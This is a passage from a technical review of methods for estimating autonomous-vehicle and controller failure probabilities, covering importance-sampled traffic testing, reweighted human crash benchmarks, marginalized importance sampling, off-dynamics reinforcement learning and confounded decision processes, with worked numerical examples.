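A whole trip through traffic involves many cars, each of which can change speed or lane several times a second. If the tester made all of them drive more dangerously all the time, each trip's weight would be a product of thousands of ratios, and the effective sample size would become very small. Later methods therefore change how cars drive only at a few critical moments, and usually change only one car at a time. The ratio is exactly 1 for every unchanged decision, so a trip with 20,000 decisions may have a weight with only three or four factors other than 1.

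How much to change the traffic at a critical moment depends on the risk of each manoeuvre. Write φ(a|x) for the natural probability that another driver makes manoeuvre a in state x, and F(x,a) for the probability that a crash follows. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the ideal sampling probability as

ψ(a|x) = φ(a|x) · F(x,a) / F(x)

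where F(x) is the sum of φ(a|x) · F(x,a) over all manoeuvres, which is the overall crash probability from that state. Suppose that a driver cuts in with probability 0.001 and that a crash follows 1% of cut-ins. If the driver stays in lane, the crash probability is 0.00001. The two manoeuvres then contribute about equally to the total risk of 0.00002, so the tester should make the driver cut in half the time. A cut-in gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and staying in lane gets a weight of about 2.

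F is the failure probability, one minus the safe probability, and a learner can estimate it with the same kind of recursion. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this very slowly, because almost every recorded step is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. In 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, proposed removing those steps from the training data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the resulting data leaves out the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. In the simplified version by Yang and colleagues, each episode starts in a critical state. The algorithm cuts out the uncritical states, joins up the critical ones, and passes the information about a crash back along the shortened chain.

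Feng and colleagues reported that traffic trained in this way speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Yang and colleagues found smaller gains in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with three cars. Plain simulation needed 70 to 157 million tests to estimate the crash rates of three automated cars, while their best method needed 1.5 to 3.7 million, or 43 to 46 times fewer.

Before testing a car, these methods use a stand-in, a simple model of how an automated car drives, to decide which moments are critical. The stand-in may be safe in situations where the real car is not. Yang and colleagues tested one car in traffic designed around a more cautious stand-in, and the weighted estimate failed to converge to the true crash rate. The tester had created a support gap, because the designed traffic rarely or never produced some of the situations in which this car crashes. Yang and colleagues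 closed the gap by combining three stand-ins with different driving styles, after which the estimates for all three cars they tested converged to the right values. This works only if, in every situation where the real car is unsafe, at least one stand-in is unsafe too, and nobody can check that for a car whose failures are still unknown.

### Sampling failures state by state

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) learn from the system under test instead of a stand-in. Their method controls the disturbances in a simulation. In a pedestrian crossing, these are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the position and speed that the car perceives. At each step, a neural network outputs a distribution of disturbances based on the current state of the episode. The method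 changes only the disturbances' probabilities, so a trajectory's weight is the product, over its steps, of each disturbance's natural probability density divided by its density under the network's distribution.

The network has few failures to learn from at first, so Delecki and colleagues also give some credit to trajectories that come close to failing. The algorithm keeps a set of trajectories and repeatedly proposes replacements. If a replacement has a higher weight, including this credit, the algorithm always accepts it. If the weight is lower, the probability of acceptance equals the ratio of the two weights. The algorithm then refits the network to the updated set. The final estimate averages over all the simulations, each with its proper weight, and counts only real failures.

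They tested the method on four systems whose failure probabilities lie between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each estimate used 50,000 simulations, and the table gives the average error as a share of the reference value.

| System | Plain simulation | Same disturbances in every state | Earlier reinforcement learning method | State-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
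| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference values come from ten million plain simulations. For the pendulum, these contain only about 200 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of about 7%. The 6% error is therefore as small as this experiment could have measured.

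The pendulum also shows that an incomplete sampling distribution can produce consistent but wrong estimates. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the method that uses the same disturbances in every state pushed it in only one direction. Over ten trials, that method's estimates were on average 54% too low, but they varied so little that they would have looked reliable to an analyst who judged them by their spread.

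### From the traffic model to the road

All these weights convert results from dangerous traffic into estimates for the traffic of the fitted model. If the model is wrong about real drivers, the estimate is wrong too, and more simulations will not help. In the earlier example, a driver in the model cuts in with probability 0.001 and the crash probability is 0.00002. If real drivers cut in twice as often, the true crash probability is 0.00003. Accelerated evaluation would still converge quickly to 0.00002, because its estimate is unbiased only for the crash probability under the model.

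One remedy is to adjust the model until its crashes match real crash statistics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated city traffic in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Their simulated drivers crash because, at each step, every driver has a small probability of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The causes fall into four groups taken from studies of real crashes. Recognition failures are the most common, at 41%.

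Liu and colleagues then scale the probability of each kind of error up or down. Let A_ki be the rate at which error i currently produces crashes of type k, and I_i the factor by which they multiply the probability of that error. The predicted rate of crash type k is

R̂_k = Σ A_ki · I_i, summed over the errors i

They choose the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that minimise the total absolute difference between the predicted and real crash rates. For example, a model might include two errors and two crash types. Overlooking the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crashes and 0.1 side crashes per million miles, and overlooking a crossing car causes 0.2 rear-end crashes and 0.4 side crashes. The model therefore predicts totals of 1.2 rear-end crashes and 0.5 side crashes. If the real rates are 1.65 and 0.45, factors of 1.5 for the first error and 0.75 for the second reproduce both rates exactly.

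The formula assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Liu and colleagues call this assumption necessary but say it holds only for small changes. For instance, some crashes happen only if two drivers are inattentive at once, so multiplying the probability of inattention by 1.5 would multiply those crashes by 2.25. Liu and colleagues therefore limit each adjustment, run the simulation again, measure the new crash rates and repeat.

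*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after calibration, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calibration aims for this kind of match. Different combinations of driver errors can also produce the same crash counts, and an automated car may cope well with some errors and badly with others. If the Michigan figures leave out unreported crashes, as crash statistics usually do, the simulated traffic also has too few crashes.

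Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. No plausible error in the traffic model would change the conclusion that it is less safe than a human driver. Crashes were so frequent that plain simulation would have found 41 in about 14,000 miles. The method matters most for a car that drives about as well as a person. For such a car, a twofold error in the traffic model could change whether it appears safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

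### Human crash records, reweighted to where driverless cars drive

Once a driverless fleet is on the road, its operator can count its crashes directly. Comparing that count fairly with human crashes is harder, because human drivers in the same county drive in different places and at different hours than the fleet does. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this by reweighting the human records. All five authors work for Waymo, whose robotaxis the benchmark is meant to evaluate.

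Suppose a county has two areas:

| Area | Human miles | Human crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 20 million | 200 | 10 | 7 million |
| Suburbs | 80 million | 240 | 3 | 3 million |

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Divide human crashes by human miles in each area, which gives 10 and 3 per million miles.
2. Multiply each rate by the driverless fleet's miles in that area, which gives 70 and 9 crashes.
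3. Add these up and divide by the fleet's total of 10 million miles, which gives 7.9 crashes per million miles.

The unadjusted human rate is 440 crashes in 100 million miles, or 4.4 per million. If the driverless fleet had 30 crashes in its 10 million miles, its rate would be 3.0 per million, which is 32% below the unadjusted benchmark and 62% below the adjusted one.

Weighting each human crash gives the same result. The fleet drives 70% of its miles downtown and people drive 20% of theirs there, so a downtown crash counts 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times. A suburban crash counts 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times. These weights adjust exposure, not transitions. They correspond to the starting-state ratio in a trajectory's weight and leave the recorded crash rate within each area unchanged, so they do not correct for people starting to drive more dangerously downtown. Each crash has only one ratio, so the weights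 do not multiply over an episode.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless miles in three counties, which they divided into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. The table shows the ratio of the adjusted human crash rate to the unadjusted rate.

| Crashes | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| With any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
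| With an airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| With a serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| With a death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

In San Francisco, for example, the benchmark for police-reported crashes rises from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show a difference in any of the three places.

The benchmark is called dynamic because it changes with where the fleet drives. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the ratio was then below 1. It rose above 1 as the service spread to the busier north-east of the city. An analyst who kept using the early ratio would have compared the later fleet with human driving in the wrong parts of the city.

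The benchmark also depends on time of day. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting for time alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes with an airbag deployed. Chen and colleagues could not combine this adjustment with the one for location because they had no data on human mileage by both place and hour.

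A later Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusts for location, hour and day of the week together. It uses detailed traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company, to compare human drivers with 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. The adjustment multiplied the human crash rate by between 1.41 and 1.71, depending on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the adjusted human benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be between 69% and 75%.

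### What the adjusted benchmark leaves out

The case for adjusting by hour is weaker than the case for adjusting by place. Scanlon and colleagues found that between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates are 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Some of this comes from darkness and some from tired or drunk drivers. The benchmark should include those drivers if it is meant to estimate how many crashes people would have had on the fleet's miles. But adjusting by hour makes the benchmark too lenient for testing whether the car drives better than a sober and alert person, because it gives extra weight to the hours with the most impaired drivers.

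The weights also cannot correct for some differences. Within a single cell, the fleet may use different streets from human drivers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such unmeasured influences may remain. They expect coarse cells to move the benchmark towards the unadjusted rate. Their mileage data lack detail on small local roads, and they did not adjust for weather. Waymo's cars stop driving in very heavy rain or fog, whereas the human records include crashes in those conditions. That would favour Waymo in the comparison, although Chen and colleagues consider such weather rare where the fleet operates.

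Independent work supports the overall finding but does not settle how large the adjustment should be. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. IIHS researchers found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers describe no weighting by hour, so this advantage does not depend on Waymo's time adjustment.

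The result varies widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven few miles there. The location adjustment matters most in San Francisco. Applying the ratio of 1.38 to the IIHS figure would change the reduction there from 35% to about 53%, although the two studies cover different periods and define crashes differently.

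Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Until 2025 the rules also covered very minor incidents, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, so IIHS had to judge which company-reported crashes were serious enough for a person to have told the police. It judged that only 22% of 736 were. Waymo's crash rate is based on 64 of these, which gives it a standard error of about 12%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the reduction would be between about 60% and 76%.

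Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how many, and so does not need mileage. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. Both differences remained when Jang reweighted the human records to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate. The turning result is less certain because it relies on a language model's reading of the crash reports. A check using only the coded fields supported it in a comparison with the unweighted human records but could not confirm it with the reweighted ones. Because the study compares only shares, it cannot show which group crashes more often per mile.

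Reweighting becomes harder when a fleet moves to a new city, because the fleet has no recorded miles there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes a model for pricing insurance in such a city. The model borrows data from cities with similar roads and traffic, and treats each software release as a possible change in risk. A new release can change how the car responds to the same road and traffic, and reweighting old miles by place and hour can't correct for that. Even in the four cities with existing records, the model gives a city's own crash history a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 and takes the rest from the pooled data.

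## Learning the weights when the transition models are unknown, since 2018

In accelerated evaluation, the weights are exact because the tester chose both distributions. A log of human driving doesn't include the drivers' action probabilities, and if the dynamics have changed, P_on is also unknown. Since 2018, researchers have learned the missing ratios from recorded data. One group of methods estimates how much more often a new policy visits each state than the logged policy did. This avoids multiplying ratios along a whole trajectory, but it corrects only for a change of policy. Another group trains classifiers to tell online transitions from offline ones and converts their output into a ratio of transition models.

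### Ratios of visited states

Suppose a robot moves one position per step around a circle. The behaviour policy goes clockwise three times out of four, and the new policy goes anticlockwise three times out of four. Over ten steps, the mean squared weight of a trajectory is about 4,800. In the long run, both policies visit every position equally often, so to estimate the average reward per step we only have to correct for the action at that step, and the mean squared weight is 2.3 however long the record is.

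In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) used a circle like this to motivate a general method. In the long run, the new policy spends a share d_π(x) of its time in state x, and the behaviour policy spends a share d_b(x). The visit ratio is w(x) = d_π(x) / d_b(x), and the method weights a reward recorded in state x after action u by w(x) · π(u|x) / b(u|x).

The records do not show d_π, but it has to satisfy a flow equation. In the long run, the share of time in a state equals the share of steps that arrive there:

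d_π(x') = Σ d_π(x) · π(u|x) · P(x'|x,u), summed over x and u

Replacing d_π with w · d_b and dividing by d_b(x') removes the transition model from view:

w(x') = the average of w(x) · π(u|x) / b(u|x) over the recorded transitions that arrive at x'

For example, a car is either near the centre of its lane or near the edge. A gentle correction leaves it near the edge 10% of the time and a sharp one 30% of the time, wherever it was before. A driver who corrects gently three times out of four spends 15% of the time near the edge. A controller that does so one time in four spends 25% there, so the true ratio is 1.67. The flow equation finds this number in the driver's log. Half of the recorded arrivals at the edge follow a gentle correction, with a policy ratio of 1/3, and half follow a sharp one, with a policy ratio of 3. Their average is 1.67. (The factor w(x) averages 1 here because the previous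 position makes no difference.)

With continuous states, two recorded transitions almost never arrive at exactly the same x', so the records can't be averaged separately for each x'. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the difference between the two sides of the equation by a test function f(x') and average over all the records. The correct w makes this average zero for every f. They therefore search for the f that moves the average furthest from zero and train w to bring it back toward zero. They also rescale w to average 1, because w = 0 everywhere would also satisfy the equation.

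### One ratio for every step

Xie and colleagues estimate a separate ratio for each step of a finite episode. They start from the known distribution of starting states and work forward one step at a time, weighting the recorded transitions by that step's policy ratio. In the earlier steering example, weighting 10,000 whole trajectories estimates the probability of staying safe with a standard error of about 0.6, which is too large to be useful. Estimating the failure probability at each step from weighted transitions and multiplying the ten one-step probabilities of staying safe reduces the standard error to about 0.006.

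Their bound on the mean squared error grows with H³ in general, but only in proportion to H if the total reward has a limit that does not depend on H. The stopped process meets this condition because its total reward is either 0 or 1. The method counts visits to each state, so it needs few enough states for each to appear many times. It also fails if, at any step, the new policy reaches a state that the behaviour policy never reaches at that step.

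### Dropping the behaviour policy

Both methods use b(u|x), and Liu and colleagues assume that a single known policy produced all the data. A log from many human drivers violates this assumption. *DualDICE* (2019) avoids the problem by learning one ratio for each state-action pair. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation and became the name for a family of such methods.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, explain the idea using the expression ½my² − ny, which is smallest at y = n/m. Here m is the share of the records with a given state and action, and n is the share of time that the new policy would spend on that pair, so the minimizing y is the desired ratio. If the pair makes up 20% of the records and 30% of the new policy's time, the minimum is at y = 1.5.

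Nobody has observed n. But if we treat y as a made-up reward, the sum of n · y over all pairs is the average reward that the new policy would earn, and a value function gives that average from the starting states. The learner can estimate the value function from recorded transitions with the usual recursion, without knowing which policy chose the actions.

*DualDICE* requires a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later steps count for less. *GenDICE* (2020) also covers the undiscounted case. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the DICE estimators all solve versions of the same linear program. Its unknowns are the shares of time spent on each state-action pair, and its constraint is the flow equation.

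These estimators have performed much worse on large problems. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, most earlier tests used tasks such as mountain car, whose state has two numbers, while a simulated humanoid's has 376. On Atari video games, the earlier ratio method they tested was unstable and often wrong by many orders of magnitude. Ordinary value learning did better on every task. Their own method first learns how often the new policy will visit each kind of state, then computes the ratios from that. It was far more accurate, but they proved that it gives the same estimate of a policy's value as using the learned visit frequencies directly, so computing the ratios does not improve that estimate. All these experiments measured expected reward, not safety violations.

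### The flow equation keeps the old dynamics

These methods treat each recorded next state as a fair sample of where the same action would lead in deployment. This is correct if the policy is the only thing that has changed. Liu and colleagues assume that both policies act under the same transition function.

If the transition model has changed, the flow equation still describes the new policy in the old system. The two-state system has only one action, so every policy ratio is 1, and w = 1 everywhere solves the equation. With these weights, the estimated probability of staying safe for ten steps remains 0.904, but the correct value is 0.817.

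The correct equation needs a ratio of transition models as well:

w(x') = the average of w(x) · [π(u|x) / b(u|x)] · [P_on(x'|x,u) / P_off(x'|x,u)] over the recorded transitions that arrive at x'

Applying this step by step to the two-state system gives a ratio of 0.903 for a system that still works after ten steps and 1.913 for one that has failed. These are the average weights of the trajectories that end in each state, so the estimate is again 0.817. But the calculation requires the transition ratio, which cannot be obtained from the flow equation.

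### Long-run visits and first failures

Even with the right dynamics, a long-run visit ratio doesn't determine the probability of avoiding failure over a given period, which is what a safety engineer usually wants to know. Suppose two systems each spend 1% of their time in a failed state. The first fails with probability 0.01 per step and, once failed, returns to work with probability 0.99 per step. For the second, these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.099. The visit ratio between the systems is 1 for both states, but the probability of avoiding failure for ten steps, starting from a working state, is 0.904 for the first and 0.990 for the second.

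Replacing each system with its stopped process helps only if the records also include the time remaining. A stopped process never leaves its failed state, so in the long run both systems spend all their time there. When the time remaining is recorded, the share of episodes in a safe state with no time left equals the safe probability, and the step-by-step ratios of Xie and colleagues can estimate it.

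A discount factor does nearly the same thing without a clock. Discounting with γ = 0.9 is equivalent to ending each episode with probability 0.1 at every step, so episodes last nine transitions on average. In the stopped process, the discounted share of time in safe states is the probability of no failure before this random end. For the two-state system online, that probability is 0.847, compared with 0.834 over exactly nine steps.

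In their survey of trajectory ratios, Chen and colleagues write that long-run ratios apply only to long-run averages, and that questions about first failure cannot be answered entirely without the product over steps. Adding time to the state is consistent with this, because it replaces each trajectory's product with a chain of estimates, one per step, in which the errors of each estimate carry over to the next.

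### Transition ratios from two classifiers

In research on changed dynamics, the source is the system that supplied most of the data, here following P_off, and the target is the system of interest, here following P_on. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the ratio between P_off and P_on without modelling either one. They pool transitions from both systems and train two classifiers to predict which system each transition came from, one using the triple (x, u, x') and the other using only the pair (x, u).

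Bayes' rule connects the two. The odds that a transition came from the target, after seeing x', are the odds before seeing it multiplied by how much more likely x' is in the target:

p(target|x,u,x') / p(source|x,u,x') = [p(target|x,u) / p(source|x,u)] · [P_on(x'|x,u) / P_off(x'|x,u)]

Dividing the odds from the classifier for triples by the odds from the classifier for pairs therefore leaves the transition ratio. If the first gives the target a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.5, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the ratio is 0.25.

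Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the pair (x, u) occurs 500 times in each data set, and x' follows it 20 times in the target and 80 times in the source. One in five of the (x, u, x') triples then comes from the target. The transition probabilities are 20/500 = 0.04 in the target and 80/500 = 0.16 in the source, so their ratio is again 0.25.

Without the second classifier, the learner would confuse rare transitions with rare state-action pairs. If the classifier for pairs had also output 0.2, the ratio would be 1, meaning that these triples were rare in the target data only because this state-action pair was rare there. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their robots performed considerably worse with only one classifier.

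The classifiers also need the action as input. In a grid world where "up" and "down" had swapped effects in one square, an earlier method whose classifier did not use actions never succeeded, while the newer method, which did use them, succeeded in 80% of trials. When actions were random, the robot moved up and down equally often in both systems, so its movements alone did not reveal the difference.

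### How classifier errors enter the weights

Small classifier errors can cause large errors in the ratio, especially when one data set is much bigger than the other. Suppose there are 200 source transitions for each target transition, and a state-action pair is equally common in both data sets. The correct target probability for the pair is about 0.0050. For a transition with a ratio of 0.25, it is about 0.0012, and overestimating it by only 0.001 raises the ratio to 0.45. Training on equal numbers of transitions from each data set avoids such small probabilities, but it reuses the same few target transitions many times, and the classifiers may memorise them. Eysenbach and colleagues added random noise to the inputs to prevent this, and their method did poorly with too little or too much noise.

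Errors in the same direction compound over an episode. If every estimated ratio is 5% too high, the product of ten ratios is 63% too high, and the product of a hundred is about 130 times too large.

For the safe probability, the natural place for the ratio is inside the backward recursion. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the value of each recorded next state by its transition ratio. In the notation of the safe probability, for a safe state x, this becomes

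Q(x, k, u) = the average of [P_on(x'|x,u) / P_off(x'|x,u)] · V(x', k−1) over the recorded next states x'

The formula corrects the learning equation and does not change the records. In the two-state system with one step left, 99% of the recorded next states are working states, which have a value of 1 and a ratio of 0.98/0.99. The rest are failures, which have a value of 0, so the result is 0.98, the correct online value. Each update uses only one ratio, but a consistent error still compounds as the recursion moves back through the episode.

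### Adding the logarithm to the reward

Eysenbach and colleagues add the logarithm of the ratio to the reward instead of using the ratio as an importance weight, because importance weights performed poorly in their experiments. A ratio of 0.25 lowers the reward for a transition by 1.39, and a ratio of 2 raises it by 0.69. A policy trained in the source with these rewards learns to avoid behaviour that would not work in the target. They named the method DARC, for domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers.

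This trains a policy but does not estimate how safe the policy is. For any given state and action, the average correction in the source is

Σ P_off(x'|x,u) · ln[P_on(x'|x,u) / P_off(x'|x,u)], summed over x'

This average is zero if the two models agree and negative otherwise, whichever system is safer. If an action's failure probability rises from 0.01 in the source to 0.02 in the target, the average correction is −0.0031. If it falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the average correction is −0.0039, so the action that becomes safer gets the larger penalty. A learner that added these corrections to the ten-step reward for safety in the two-state system would get an average total of 0.875, whereas the safe probability is 0.904 offline and 0.817 online.

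The policy DARC finds is guaranteed to earn nearly the highest possible reward in the target if two conditions hold. The best target policy must earn about the same reward in the source, and every transition that is possible in the target must also be possible in the source.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots, each with a joint that worked in the source but not in the target, and on a fourth task with an obstacle in the target that was absent from the source. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the return (total reward per episode) of a policy trained directly in the target, using 5 to 10 times fewer target transitions. Ordinary training in the source did much worse, and on one robot the policy gradually learned to rely on the joint that would not work in the target.

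Another DARC experiment is more relevant to safety. A simulated humanoid practised in a source where every episode lasted 300 steps, even if it fell. In the target, a fall ended the episode. The task gave no reward, but DARC still learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode. Continuing after a fall was possible only in the source, so DARC penalised it heavily. Policies trained on the zero reward alone fell immediately. The target resembles a stopped process, and the result shows that the reward correction can teach a robot to avoid failures. The experiment measured how long the robot stayed up and did not test how accurately the probability of a fall could be predicted.

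### When source and target overlap less

Neither weights nor logarithms can represent a transition that never occurs in the source. Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, created such support gaps by adding random disturbances to the movements of four simulated robots. They drew the disturbances from ranges that overlapped only partly between source and target, using three degrees of overlap for each robot, which made twelve tasks. The returns of both DARC and importance weighting dropped sharply as the overlap shrank.

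Their own method adds two steps before DARC's reward correction. The first samples source transitions in proportion to the square root of the transition ratio, so those that resemble the target appear more often. They use the square root because the full ratio would leave too little variety in the data. In the two-state system, the square root would raise the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.014, not to the correct 0.02. The second step blends pairs of source and target transitions into artificial ones by taking weighted averages of their states, actions and rewards.

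The method matched the return of training directly in the target on most tasks and exceeded it on six of the twelve. Removing either addition reduced the return. Le Pham Van and colleagues did not count safety violations, and blending transitions is a risky way to estimate them, because averaging a car that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a car that drives through the obstacle. They acknowledge that some blended transitions could not happen in the target, and they do not blend transitions that end an episode.

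In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found another weakness of DARC. Its policy produces good trajectories in the source, but the same actions can lead to different states in the target. They therefore treated the source trajectories as demonstrations and trained a second policy to pass through the same states in the target, even if that required different actions. They trained this policy mainly in the source too, using clipped transition ratios to correct for the difference in dynamics, with one target transition for every hundred source transitions.

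The table gives average returns. In the first three rows, one joint failed in the source but worked in the target. The joint always failed for the half-cheetah and failed 80% of the time for the other two. In the last three rows, gravity was 1.5 times as strong in the target.

| Robot and change | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | Imitation in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, joint | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 |
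| Ant, joint | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 |
| Walker, joint | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 |
| Half-cheetah, gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 |
| Ant, gravity | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 |
| Walker, gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 |

The first two columns show that a policy's return in the source can greatly overstate its return under changed conditions. The walker's return was 4,130 in the source but 257 under stronger gravity. Imitation recovered most or all of the lost return, although its results for the half-cheetah under stronger gravity varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,021.

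Guo and colleagues clipped every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. With these limits, a simpler method that only weights the training losses did about as well on two of the four robots with a joint failure. Wider or narrower limits reduced its return considerably but affected imitation less.

These experiments again measured return, which can hide failures. Suppose a steady walker earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps and never falls. A faster one earns 6 points per step but falls halfway through every second episode. The faster walker has the higher average return, 4,500 against 3,000, but its probability of completing an episode safely is 0.5 instead of 1.

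### Truncating ratios and filtering records

Chai and colleagues address the case where all the data have already been collected. They show that simply pooling source and target records introduces bias, because the same action leads to different future values in the two systems. In the two-state system, for instance, adding 100 online transitions to 10,000 offline ones raises the estimated failure probability only from 0.0100 to 0.0101.

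One of their estimators learns each transition density with a neural network and divides one by the other. To keep the ratio from becoming very large, it replaces any source density below a fixed minimum with that minimum. The theory assumes that the true densities never fall below the minimum, which rules out support gaps. If some do, the truncated ratios are too low, which biases the estimate in the same direction as capping trajectory weights.

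When target records are scarce, Chai and colleagues estimate the source density first and use the target records only to learn the ratio. This helps if the ratio is a simpler function than either density, as it might be if worn tyres changed the car's response in a similar way everywhere. Their method aims to maximise cumulative reward and does not measure safety violations, but its finite horizon and backward recursion make it easier than DARC to adapt to the safe probability.

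Filtering keeps source transitions that look plausible in the target and discards the rest, so it doesn't need precise ratios. The decision is local, so a learner could keep records from straight roads and drop those from bends. In *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is to maximize expected return in the target.

A filter can be worse than no correction for estimating safety. In the two-state system, a working transition has a ratio of 0.99 and a failure has a ratio of 2. A rule that discards every transition with a ratio above 1.5 would keep every working transition and remove every failure, so the estimated safe probability would be 1.

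Filtering improves average scores when the goal is return. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compares four methods on sixteen robot tasks. A standard offline method, IQL, averaged 67.4, and two filtering methods, IGDF and OTDF, averaged 70.6 and 73.4. The paper's new method, designed to withstand changes in dynamics, averaged 80.6 and scored highest on twelve tasks. OTDF scored highest on three of the other four. The comparison does not include safety violations.

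### Learning the target's dynamics from few records

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOBODY*, argue that reward penalties and filters both train the policy mostly where the source and target agree, so it may never learn about good behaviour elsewhere. Their method instead learns a model of the target and uses it to generate new transitions.

Their data contain 200 source transitions for each target transition, so a model trained on the mixture would mostly reproduce the source. They avoid this by assuming that the systems differ in which action leads from a given state to a given next state. One neural network translates source actions into a common code, and another does the same for target actions. The rest of the model is shared, so it can learn from both data sets. The policy then trains on both generated and recorded transitions, with a penalty where the model is uncertain.

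Their method raised average return by 44% over the baselines when gravity or friction changed, and by 25% when the robot's joints or body shape changed. These results do not include safety violations either. The assumption is reasonable for a car with worn tyres, because a slightly sharper steering angle may produce the same turn as before. It fails if a tyre has burst and no steering angle produces that turn.

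All these methods learn what has changed from the target records, which may contain very few failures. Suppose there are a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. If one online step in 50 leads to a failure, the target records contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. If one step in 10,000 leads to a failure, about 60% of such data sets contain none. A classifier trained on one of those could treat failures as occurring only in the source and give them a ratio near zero, making the estimated safe probability close to 1. A shared model might still predict the failures by learning how the tyres respond in ordinary driving and extrapolating to the point where they lose their grip. The estimate would then depend on whether the extrapolation holds in situations missing from the target records.

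## Hidden variables that make recorded actions look safer than they are

Methods that learn what has changed need records from the target system, and none exist before a controller's first drive. A log of human driving is available, but a confounder may distort it. For example, drivers may brake harder on slippery roads when the sensors do not record the road surface.

### The confounded Markov decision process

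Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, model this situation by adding a confounder w to every step of a Markov decision process. (The letter w now stands for the hidden variable, not for a weight.) Jing and Nakahira use the same model. Each recorded step has three stages:

1. Given the visible state x, the confounder takes the value w with probability P(w|x).
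2. The driver sees both and chooses action u with probability b(u|x,w).
3. The next state is x' with probability P(x'|x,u,w).

Online, the first and third stages are the same, but the controller sees only x and chooses u with probability π(u|x).

In the records, action u comes with whatever values of w led drivers to choose it:

P_off(x'|x,u) = [Σ P(w|x) · b(u|x,w) · P(x'|x,u,w)] / [Σ P(w|x) · b(u|x,w)], both summed over w

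The controller takes action u regardless of w, so the driver's choice drops out:

P_on(x'|x,u) = Σ P(w|x) · P(x'|x,u,w), summed over w

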